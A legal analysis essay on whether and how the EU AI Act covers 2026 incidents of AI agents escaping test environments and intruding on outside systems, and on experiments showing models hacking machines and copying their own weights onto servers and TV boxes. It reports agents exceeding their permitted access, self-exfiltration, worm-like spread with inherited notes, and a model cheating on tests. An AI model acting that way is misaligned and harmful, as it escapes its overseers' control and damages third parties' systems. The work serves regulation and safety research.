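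None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a model copying itself. The models sent out commands, messages and code. Anthropic's package comes closest, because code produced by a model ran on 15 outside machines, but the package was not a copy of the model. The DseWiki notes resemble text that spreads from one AI assistant to another, but they stayed on one site and the agents came to them.

The incidents still raise the same legal questions as self-replication would. A model that moved its weights to a rented server during an evaluation would also be unreleased, and the same authority would have to deal with the same company. If the Act doesn't cover an agent that breaks into Hugging Face during a test, it doesn't cover a model that leaves a copy of itself there either.

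### Whether the Act applies before release

Two exclusions in Article 2 of the AI Act make it hard to apply the Act to these incidents. Article 2(6) excludes pure scientific research, but it is of little use to a commercial laboratory because most of its experimental models are being developed into products. Article 2(8) is the bigger obstacle because it excludes all research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. An unreleased model may also fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which contains a matching exception.

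The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* points out that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred. A test that reaches the internet by accident is one example. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to test inside a simulation, so on a literal reading their accidents were not real-world tests. A company would then lose the exclusion by planning a supervised field trial but keep it if carelessness let a test reach the internet. A court might reject that result, and would find this easier in Anthropic's case, where the set-up left a connection open, than where agents broke out of a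 closed environment.

The European Commission thinks the duties apply before a model is released. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares's September 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, quotes the Commission's position that providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate each model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general abilities.

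The text of the Act gives decent support to the view that providers' duties begin before a model is sold. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate models before first placing them on the market and manage risks along the entire lifecycle. Recital 115 covers cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

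But these duties also make sense as conditions of sale. On that reading, a company that wants to sell a model must have evaluated it properly beforehand, and the Commission can check once the model is released. If the company abandons the model before release, no duty becomes enforceable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, seems to read the law this way. In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, he said that developers must have addressed the safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and noted that the recent incidents happened during testing.

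Commission officials have also said that whether the law applies depends on the consequences. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the EU can enforce the law against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", if the provider's loss of control affects the internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

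Suppose a company gives an open network connection to a model that may be able to copy itself, checks nothing, and the model happens not to escape. The company has already broken the law on the lifecycle view, but has done nothing wrong yet on the consequences view. The consequences view leaves the duty to prevent an escape with little effect, because the duty begins only when the escape does.

The consequences view is also harder to find in the Act, because no article brings an excluded test back into scope when it goes wrong. Its best support is Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. An agent that enters another company's systems and reads personal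 data there affects people's rights. But Article 2(8) depends on the date of release and has no wording about effects that the recital could help interpret.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the AI Act, reject the Commission's reading. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), they said in September that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing and leaves people and companies in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments. Benifei helped negotiate the text, so his view carries some weight. But the four also want new liability rules, and a gap in the existing law helps their case. The Commission has the opposite incentive, because it has been telling the public that its current rules are sufficient.

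Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious in Soares' article. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He attributes the difficulty to the Act's product-law terms, which do not fit a model that has affected real systems without being for sale. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who go further and think the research exemption covers testing.

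The sceptics have the better argument when a company has never released a model in any form, because the wording of Article 2(8) is clear and a spokesman's statement cannot change it. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and no case has reached it.

### New versions of models already on sale

The sceptics' argument is much weaker when the model under test is a new version of one that customers already use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If a company sells a model in March and tests a further-trained version in June, the June test concerns a model already on the market. Article 2(8) covers only testing before release, so on this reading it does not exclude the June test. A model from a new pre-training run counts as a new model, so the exclusion is available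 for tests before its release.

The 2026 incidents probably fall on both sides of this distinction. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol or an earlier version was already on sale in the Union, the evaluation was not pre-release testing for Sol. It may still have been pre-release testing for the other model, even though that model's agents took part in the same attack.

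The three Claude models, which Anadolu Agency reported were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, raise the same problem. Opus 4.7 is a commercial model, so it matters whether each test took place before or after its release. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a limited number of partners. Supplying a few business customers in the Union would be enough to count as placing it on the market, but the US government sharply restricted distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, so it isn't clear that it had any such customers. The internal model is the hardest to bring under the Act, unless it shares its pre-training with a model on sale.

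An unreleased model can also lose its exemption because of how the company uses it. Recital 97 exempts internal processes only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A laboratory that only runs experiments on the model would meet this condition, but one that relies on the model to write the software it sells might not.

Treating related versions as one model has two drawbacks for enforcement. Outsiders usually cannot tell which versions share a pre-training run, so the AI Office depends on the provider to tell it. A later version may also get extra time to comply, because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027, and the later version would legally be the same model.

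### Whether the company must report it

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's published template for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

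Article 3(49) determines what is serious. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. A larger problem for self-replication is that the list contains only harms. If a model rents a server with money it has legitimately received, copies itself there and damages nothing, no serious incident has occurred under the Act, even though people may have lost control of the model.

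The Code of Practice fills part of this gap. It sets deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company has two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". While a case is unresolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of resolving the case.

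A signatory to the Code whose model takes its own weights out of secure storage has five days to report it, even if the copy never does any harm. This is probably the clearest rule on self-replication for general-purpose models. However, Article 3(49) of the AI Act does not list cybersecurity breaches, so the Act may not require companies to report such an event, and a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not. If an agent copies only its surrounding program to another machine while its model stays on the company's server, the weights have not been exfiltrated, and the five-day deadline applies only if the agent mounted a serious attack in the process.

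The incidents fit these rules unevenly:

| Incident | Closest harm in Article 3(49) | First report due under the Code | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Harm to property, or a breach of data protection duties | 5 days | Reported it |
| Anthropic's three organisations | The same | 5 days | Informed the Commission before going public |
| DseWiki | Harm to property, if serious enough | 15 days, or 5 if the attempts on the site count as a serious attack | Reported it, date unknown |
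| RubyGems | None, on OpenAI's account | None, on OpenAI's account | Filed no formal report |
| A model copies its weights to a rented server and damages nothing (hypothetical) | None | 5 days | – |

The attack on Hugging Face is the easiest real case to classify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The definition in Article 3(49) makes this plausible. Hugging Face was an identifiable company with damaged systems, whereas the next agent to leave a test might move through several networks and harm nothing the article protects. The paper qualifies the reporting duty with the phrase "If We're Lucky", which is fair because the duty depends on the kind of damage an escaped agent happens to do.

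The DseWiki report is more surprising, because thousands of unwanted edits to a programmers' wiki are a nuisance to the people who run it, but it is a stretch to call them serious harm to property. Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. He declined to say when it had arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it before or after the researchers made the incident public a few days earlier. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but Regnier's confirmation is better evidence because it is specific and on the record.

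Euractiv suggested that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty rather narrowly, because it had reported the Hugging Face incident, apparently its most serious, but not the others. OpenAI's report of the DseWiki incident weakens that inference, although the company may have reported it only under public pressure.

A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The known facts do not support Soares's view that the Act required a report. If the agents only fetched public information, there was nothing to report. If they tried and failed to exploit a flaw, there may have been no harm, and Article 3(49) covers incidents that lead to harm. Under the Code, near misses matter mainly as background to a serious incident that a company is already reporting. This is a weakness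 in how the rules handle self-replication, because a model's failed attempt to copy itself is a warning that a regulator would want.

All of these deadlines also depend on the company knowing what its agents have done. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, brought both DseWiki and RubyGems to public attention. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission has learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting. This should shorten the time between discovering an incident and reporting it, but it does not address incidents the company has not discovered.

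### What the Commission can do

Articles 90 to 93 give the Commission increasingly intrusive powers, most of which it exercises through the AI Office. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a technical interface or to the source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert.

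Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can require a provider to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the article's general power to demand compliance, as adopted in 2024, refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not to Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission would therefore normally have to evaluate a model before demanding better containment.

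Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The timing of the 2026 incidents complicates any fine. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the end of the activity on DseWiki. A company fined for the intrusions could object that the penalty did not yet apply when they happened. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a company that still owed a report after 2 August or gave a misleading answer to a later request.

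The powers also depend on the same disputed definition as the duties. They concern general-purpose AI models and their providers, and a model that a company uses only for research before release may not legally count as one. Soares finds it unclear how the powers to restrict and recall models work when a model was never on the market but an accident during testing has affected a real system. Benifei's list of powers in the same article ends with restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which is consistent with his reading of the exemption.

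The Commission has not yet needed to decide whether unreleased models are covered. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so it can ask how they secure and monitor those models. Their answers will include much of the equipment and many of the procedures they also use for unreleased ones.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the heading "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Arab48 reports that they went to more than 30 providers, including Chinese ones. Virkkunen said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other topics were external testing and monitoring models after release.

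In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong a word. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Commission distinguishes between simple requests and requests made by formal decision, and that it was not public which kind the companies had received. The Commission had not established a breach or imposed a penalty.

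On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, and which models had behaved unexpectedly. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations were also possible, which implies that none was open at the time. No further formal step had become public by early December.

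The AI Office's caution may partly reflect its size. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts its staff at 145, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. AFP later reported a total of around 125. A few dozen specialists must read the replies of more than 30 companies, some of which run over a thousand agents in a single test. Benifei and Pandit both think the office needs more people and technical expertise. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

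Opinions differ on where the office should concentrate its effort. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the new powers, wants it to focus on the few companies that develop the most capable models. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against spending all enforcement resources on cyber offence and loss of control, and wants fundamental rights and risks to society to receive proper attention too. Her concern about enforcement driven by headlines is reasonable, but the office has a reason beyond headlines to ask which agents left their test environments, since it has no other reliable way of finding out.

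Two further obstacles are political. American export controls kept the EU's cybersecurity agency from testing Mythos for months, and an EU official conceded that the same problem could arise again. Such delays make a legal right to evaluate models less useful. The official also admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology.

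### Recalling a model that has copied itself

Even if the Commission won the argument about testing and ordered a company to recall an unreleased model that had copied itself, it is unclear what the company would have to do. The Act defines recall only for AI systems that deployers have already received, and Article 93 uses the word for models without defining it. A model that was never available outside the company cannot be recalled in the ordinary sense. Restricting its availability on the market would prevent a future launch but would not affect copies already running.

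The company's options would depend on what the agents had copied. If they had copied only the software around the model, and not the model itself, the company could stop them by cutting off their access to the model. An order to do this quickly would be useful, though the company would probably act before receiving one.

Code that runs without the model is harder to remove. Anthropic could warn the owners of the 15 affected systems and ask a registry to take down a malicious package, but it could not delete the package from the owners' machines without access to them. Entering those machines uninvited to remove it would raise the same problem of unauthorised access as the original incident.

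If the model had copied its weights, the company could not have shut down the copies itself. It could have helped to identify them and told hosting companies what to look for, and the Commission could presumably have demanded such help as a mitigation measure. But Article 93 allows the Commission to give orders only to providers, not to the hosting company that rents out the server, the owner of a hijacked computer or a foreign network operator.

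Pandit also notes that even when a model stays where it is, a company can respond to an order by shutting it down and using a different one, which leaves in place the conditions that allowed the incident. He suggests that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. For self-replication, such restrictions would be more useful than recall, because a model cannot copy itself to machines it cannot connect to. But the Commission would have to order them before the copying began, when the company has its best argument, under Article 2(8), that the Act does not yet apply.

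## Small open-weight models that spread between machines

A company can usually stop an agent that escapes from a test, because the model still runs on the company's servers. Nobody can stop an open-weight model this way. People who download one can remove its safety controls, retrain it for a particular task and run it without a commercial provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains.

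In 2026 two research groups tested how close current models come to working as a worm that carries its own weights. One group used servers with powerful graphics processors, and the other used cheap household devices.

### Copies on powerful servers

The server experiment comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one machine and the address of another, which ran a web application with a deliberate weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of the second machine, copy a model and its surrounding program there, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The break-in is new, because the earlier Fudan experiments gave the agent valid login details.

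The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models, Claude and GPT, could not because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so the researchers stored the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the first machine and told the closed models to install those. The much-quoted 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which Claude installed a Qwen model on a machine it had broken into, not the rate at which it copied itself.

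| Model in control | Weights it copied | Working copies, refusals left out | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

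The published percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. This makes sense for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, but less so for closed models, where refusals are part of the product. GPT-5.4 ties with Qwen3.6-27B in the published figures but falls well behind when refused runs are included. The samples are also small. For example, 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%.

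Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour. In 20 of its 32 failures, it never gained control of the target. In another 11, it copied all its weights but couldn't get the copy running. Installing the software needed to run the copy was a serious obstacle, and companies are training models to do this kind of task better.

In a separate run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. The copies continued to Finland and then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026).

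This was one successful chain. In a more systematic test, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the steps were independent, it would complete all three in about one in a thousand attempts. A worm could try again, but repeated failures give defenders more chances to notice it.

Palisade also published a simulator, in which Opus produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours. That is nearly 14 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The 13,000 figure depends mostly on that assumption. The copies that Opus made in the experiment also ran Qwen, so they would have continued replicating at Qwen's lower rate.

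The biggest uncertainty is how many suitable targets exist outside the lab. Each test machine had a single easy weakness, no defensive software and login details within the agent's reach. It also had a suitable graphics processor and enough disk space, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this. They also told the agents to break in and replicate, so the results measure whether agents can do this, not whether they would try without being told to. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

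A worm of this kind would also be conspicuous, because the larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes and moving them creates a lot of traffic. However, companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size, and each replication took only 30 to 60 minutes. Experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals automating familiar attacks than about AI getting out of control. That is a fair point about motive, but if a criminal releases a self-copying agent, the authorities still have to find the copies.

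### Copies on television boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, suggests that self-replication does not depend entirely on expensive hardware. It describes tests of several abilities that a worm on household devices would need. News coverage sometimes reported these tests as a single combined result, which nobody obtained.

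In a test of computing power, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across all of them. At four bits per weight, a common form of compression, such a model takes up about 13 gigabytes, or less than one gigabyte per box. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes, which is too slow for a chatbot but could still be enough for a worm, because no user is waiting for its output.

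In another test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B had to get itself running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. These included small developer boards, but also Macs, a server and a data-centre processor, so the result is stronger evidence that the model can adapt to different hardware than that it could run on a household appliance such as a smart oven.

The spreading test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, all left without password protection by the researchers. GLM-5.2 completed the cycle on all eight in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. The model has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes GLM-5.2 as copying itself over,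 which isn't quite right. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle without GLM-5.2 directing it.

Tom's Hardware rightly concludes that the models that can run the whole sequence are too big for the devices, while the models that fit cannot yet run it reliably. This is consistent with Anthropic's own summary, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026).

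When copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, the success rate in one test rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This improvement did not require changing the model's weights. A first-generation success rate can therefore underestimate how often later copies will succeed if the worm passes on its notes.

To estimate the possible scale, Zhou and Freeman looked at Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, most of them off-brand TV boxes. They expect an AI worm's infections to double over days. Growing from one device to two million would take about 21 doublings, or roughly two months at an assumed three days each. This leaves more time to respond than an ordinary worm does, but only if somebody can clean the devices faster than the worm infects them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading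 Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) notes that the researchers called their estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one botnet.

Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP in the same report that the findings were unsurprising but that nobody had independently verified them. He thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are currently the bigger threat. Security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that hackers already hijack household devices and that AI adds speed and scale. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) likewise finds the threat "less novel than it seems". Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the open models in its tests compete with its own, and critics in the White House and Silicon Valley have accused it of stoking fear to protect its market. That is a reason to want the tests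 repeated, although the company was fairly open about how easy it had made them.

### Whether the forecast has come true

Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's level on these tests by the end of 2026. They write that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The 2026 date applies to ability in a simplified test, not to worms on people's home computers.

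By early December, no published test appeared to have confirmed the forecast. The closest later result came at the end of October, when Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a large model that succeeded GLM-5.2, had completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Irregular, the company that ran the tests, called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. The report describes no tests of self-replication or of small models, so it provides little evidence for or against the forecast.

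In one sense Palisade had already gone further in May, when a 27-billion-parameter model completed the whole process of breaking into a machine and copying itself there. But that model needed a powerful processor. No published experiment combines a small model, cheap devices and ordinary security. The legal question does not depend on such an experiment, because developers have already published models of the relevant size and the AI Act applies to them.

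### Between two compute marks

The Act's rules on general-purpose models depend largely on how much computation was used in training. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than an indicative 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

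Suppose that a developer trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The number of tokens is an assumption, not a figure that Alibaba has given for Qwen3.6-27B. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about

6 × 27 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

This is 24 times the lower threshold of 10^23 and about a quarter of the higher threshold of 10^25. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption, because a model of this size passes the lower threshold after about 0.6 trillion tokens but needs about 62 trillion to reach the higher one.

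Some larger models took even less compute to train. The "A10B" in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B means that only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters are used for each token, and the rule of thumb uses that smaller number. With the same 15 trillion tokens, this gives an estimated 9 × 10^23 floating-point operations for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 3.6 × 10^23 for Gemma4-26B-A4B. All of these small models are very probably general-purpose models under the Act, and none comes near the presumption of systemic risk.

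Generating synthetic training data could raise the compute count, but producing a token takes only about two operations per active parameter. A generator with 100 billion active parameters would have to produce about 38 trillion tokens, more than twice the assumed training set, to lift the 27-billion-parameter model from 2.4 × 10^24 to 10^25 operations.

It is harder to tell whether GLM-5.2 crossed the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. If training used all 744 billion parameters for every token, the model would cross it after 2.2 trillion tokens. If training used 40 billion parameters per token, that would take about 42 trillion tokens. The model's legal status therefore depends on training details that its developer knows best.

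Anthropic assumes in its forecast that next year's small models will do what this year's large ones do. If better training methods make this possible, small models will get better at replicating while their training compute stays below the AI Act's fixed threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk will never apply to them.

### The duties that remain

A provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has few duties, mostly in Article 53. Article 53(2) removes some of them for open-source models, and Article 54 exempts providers of those models from appointing a representative in the Union.

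| Duty | Closed model, or open weights with a restrictive licence | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No |
| Inform businesses that build on the model | Yes | No |
| Have a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No |

Both kinds of provider must also cooperate with the Commission. None of these duties requires them to find out whether a model can copy itself, to limit that ability or to report it. An open-source developer could know from its own tests that its model does what Qwen3.6-27B did for Palisade, publish it anyway and still comply fully with the AI Act if its copyright policy and training summary were in order.

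The open-source exception is not the main cause of this gap. A developer that kept the same 27-billion-parameter model closed would have to document its architecture, training process, data and energy use, among other things, but not evaluation results or adversarial tests, which the Act requires only for models with systemic risk. Abolishing the exception would therefore give the AI Office more documentation about small models without requiring developers to test whether they can replicate.

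### When the open-source exceptions fall away

The Act contains two open-source exceptions. The one in Article 53(2) covers models, and it applies if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 was released under the very permissive MIT licence, so it should meet at least the licence condition.

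Llama 3.1 8B, the model that GLM-5.2 installed on the test devices, probably does not qualify for the exception. Its licence requires very large companies to ask Meta for separate permission, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences with such user thresholds, as well as those limited to research or non-commercial use. A developer can also lose the exception by charging for the model or requiring users to buy support. The exception ends if the model poses systemic risk, which is the only one of these conditions that concerns danger.

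Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, such as an agent that combines a model with a program for running commands. The exemption does not apply to high-risk systems or to those covered by the prohibitions or the transparency rules. On a literal reading, a complete self-replicating agent outside these categories would be exempt from the Act if its author published it under an open-source licence, though the rules on general-purpose models would still cover the model inside it. An author who keeps the agent private cannot rely on the exemption, but this hardly matters in practice because the Act imposes almost no duties for an agent that belongs to no risk tier.

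A decent argument for treating open models leniently is that outsiders can examine them, as the Palisade and Anthropic experiments did. However, the same openness lets a worm take the weights along. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, where Alibaba had published them, instead of transferring them from the first machine.

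### From the developer to a stranger's device

Suppose a company in Beijing publishes a 27-billion-parameter model. Somebody in Poland retrains it so that it no longer refuses requests and uploads the result. Somebody in Portugal builds an agent around this version and tells it to spread, and a copy ends up on a TV box in Austria.

The company is the provider of the original model. The Act applies to it even though it is in Beijing and charges nothing, because a business that offers a model for download in Europe places it on the Union market. But its remaining duties concern copyright and training data. It cannot see who downloads the model from a mirror site, and the Act does not require it to track those downloads.

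The person in Poland removed the model's refusals, which is the change that matters most for misuse. But under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the change uses a large share of the computing needed to train the original, and removing refusals uses very little. So the retrained version probably has no provider of its own, and the original company can reasonably object that it did not make that version.

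The person in Portugal has the clearest connection to what happens. They built an agent and put it into service for their own use, which may well make them the provider of an AI system. They may also be its deployer, unless they acted in a purely personal capacity. The Act does not say whether extortion counts as a professional activity. Neither role requires them to contain the agent unless the system is high-risk, and the Act does not list spreading as a high-risk use. Criminal law fits this person much better.

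The owner of the television box in Austria is not the copy's deployer, and the evidence linking the copy to Portugal may be weak. In Palisade's long chain, each copy launched the next and forwarded the original prompt. Investigators might therefore find that prompt on every machine, but it would not necessarily identify its author.

If the controlling model stays on a server, as GLM-5.2 did in Anthropic's test, somebody is paying for a very large machine, and the company that rents it out can switch it off. The small models already installed would remain on the devices, but judging by Anthropic's results, they could not reliably continue by themselves. The public platforms from which a worm downloads weights are another useful point of control. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models cover neither the hosting company nor these platforms, because the Act's duties and the Commission's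 orders are aimed at the model's provider.

### Designating a small model

If the Commission designated a small model as one with systemic risk, the open-source exception would no longer cover it, and its developer would have to meet the duties in Article 55. In theory, this would close the gap in the developer's obligations.

The obstacle is that the Commission must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Palisade's published rates, which the Commission could cite, do not show that a small model is generally equal to a frontier model. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, but only on one task with weak targets, and Opus 4.6 did far better.

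Impact is a more promising route, because a model running on two million hijacked devices would clearly have a large one. Annex XIII, however, refers to registered users rather than devices. It presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model, and it also counts registered end-users. People who download weights often do not register with anyone, and the owner of an infected television box is not a user. The criteria leave room for other evidence, but the best evidence would be available only once an outbreak had begun.

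The Commission can update Annex XIII by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and could add self-replication to the criteria. This would make it easier to justify examining small models more closely. It would not lower the threshold, because Article 51 itself requires equivalence.

If the Commission did designate a small model after publication, the designation would have little effect. The developer would have to evaluate the model but could no longer change the copies other people hold. It could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to use it. Securing the weights would be pointless because they would already be public. The Commission could demand that the developer withdraw the model, and the wording of Article 93 may allow this even without a designation. But the developer could only remove its own uploads, and a licence such as MIT allows everybody who already has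 the weights to pass them on.

A developer outside the EU would have to appoint a representative in the Union, whom the AI Office could contact, because the exemption from that duty does not cover models with systemic risk. A fine is a credible threat to a company with customers or assets in Europe, but a much weaker one to a laboratory that has neither and only uploads its models. A worm's author could also switch to a model that has not been designated. Anthropic's tests alone used small models from Alibaba, Google and Meta.

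Designation could still influence what the developer publishes next. The duties would carry over to later versions from the same pre-training run, so the developer would have to assess each version before release. A model from a new run would need its own designation. Designation would be most useful before the developer uploaded the weights, but at that point the model has no users and outsiders have not been able to test whether it can copy itself.

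## An agent that changes itself after release

Most of the duties discussed so far concern what a developer releases. But software can change after release without anyone publishing a new version. The AI Act's main rules on such changes apply to high-risk systems, so the best test case is an agent that rewrites itself while in a high-risk use.

Suppose a software vendor sells a retailer an agent that ranks applicants for shop jobs. Every night the agent reviews the day's work, rewrites its own instructions and tools, and stores lessons in a memory that it consults the next day. When applications pile up, it launches copies of itself to share the work. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment, so the agent is high-risk. The vendor is its provider and the retailer is its deployer, and the high-risk duties will apply to both from 2 December 2027.

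### A self-improving agent that exists

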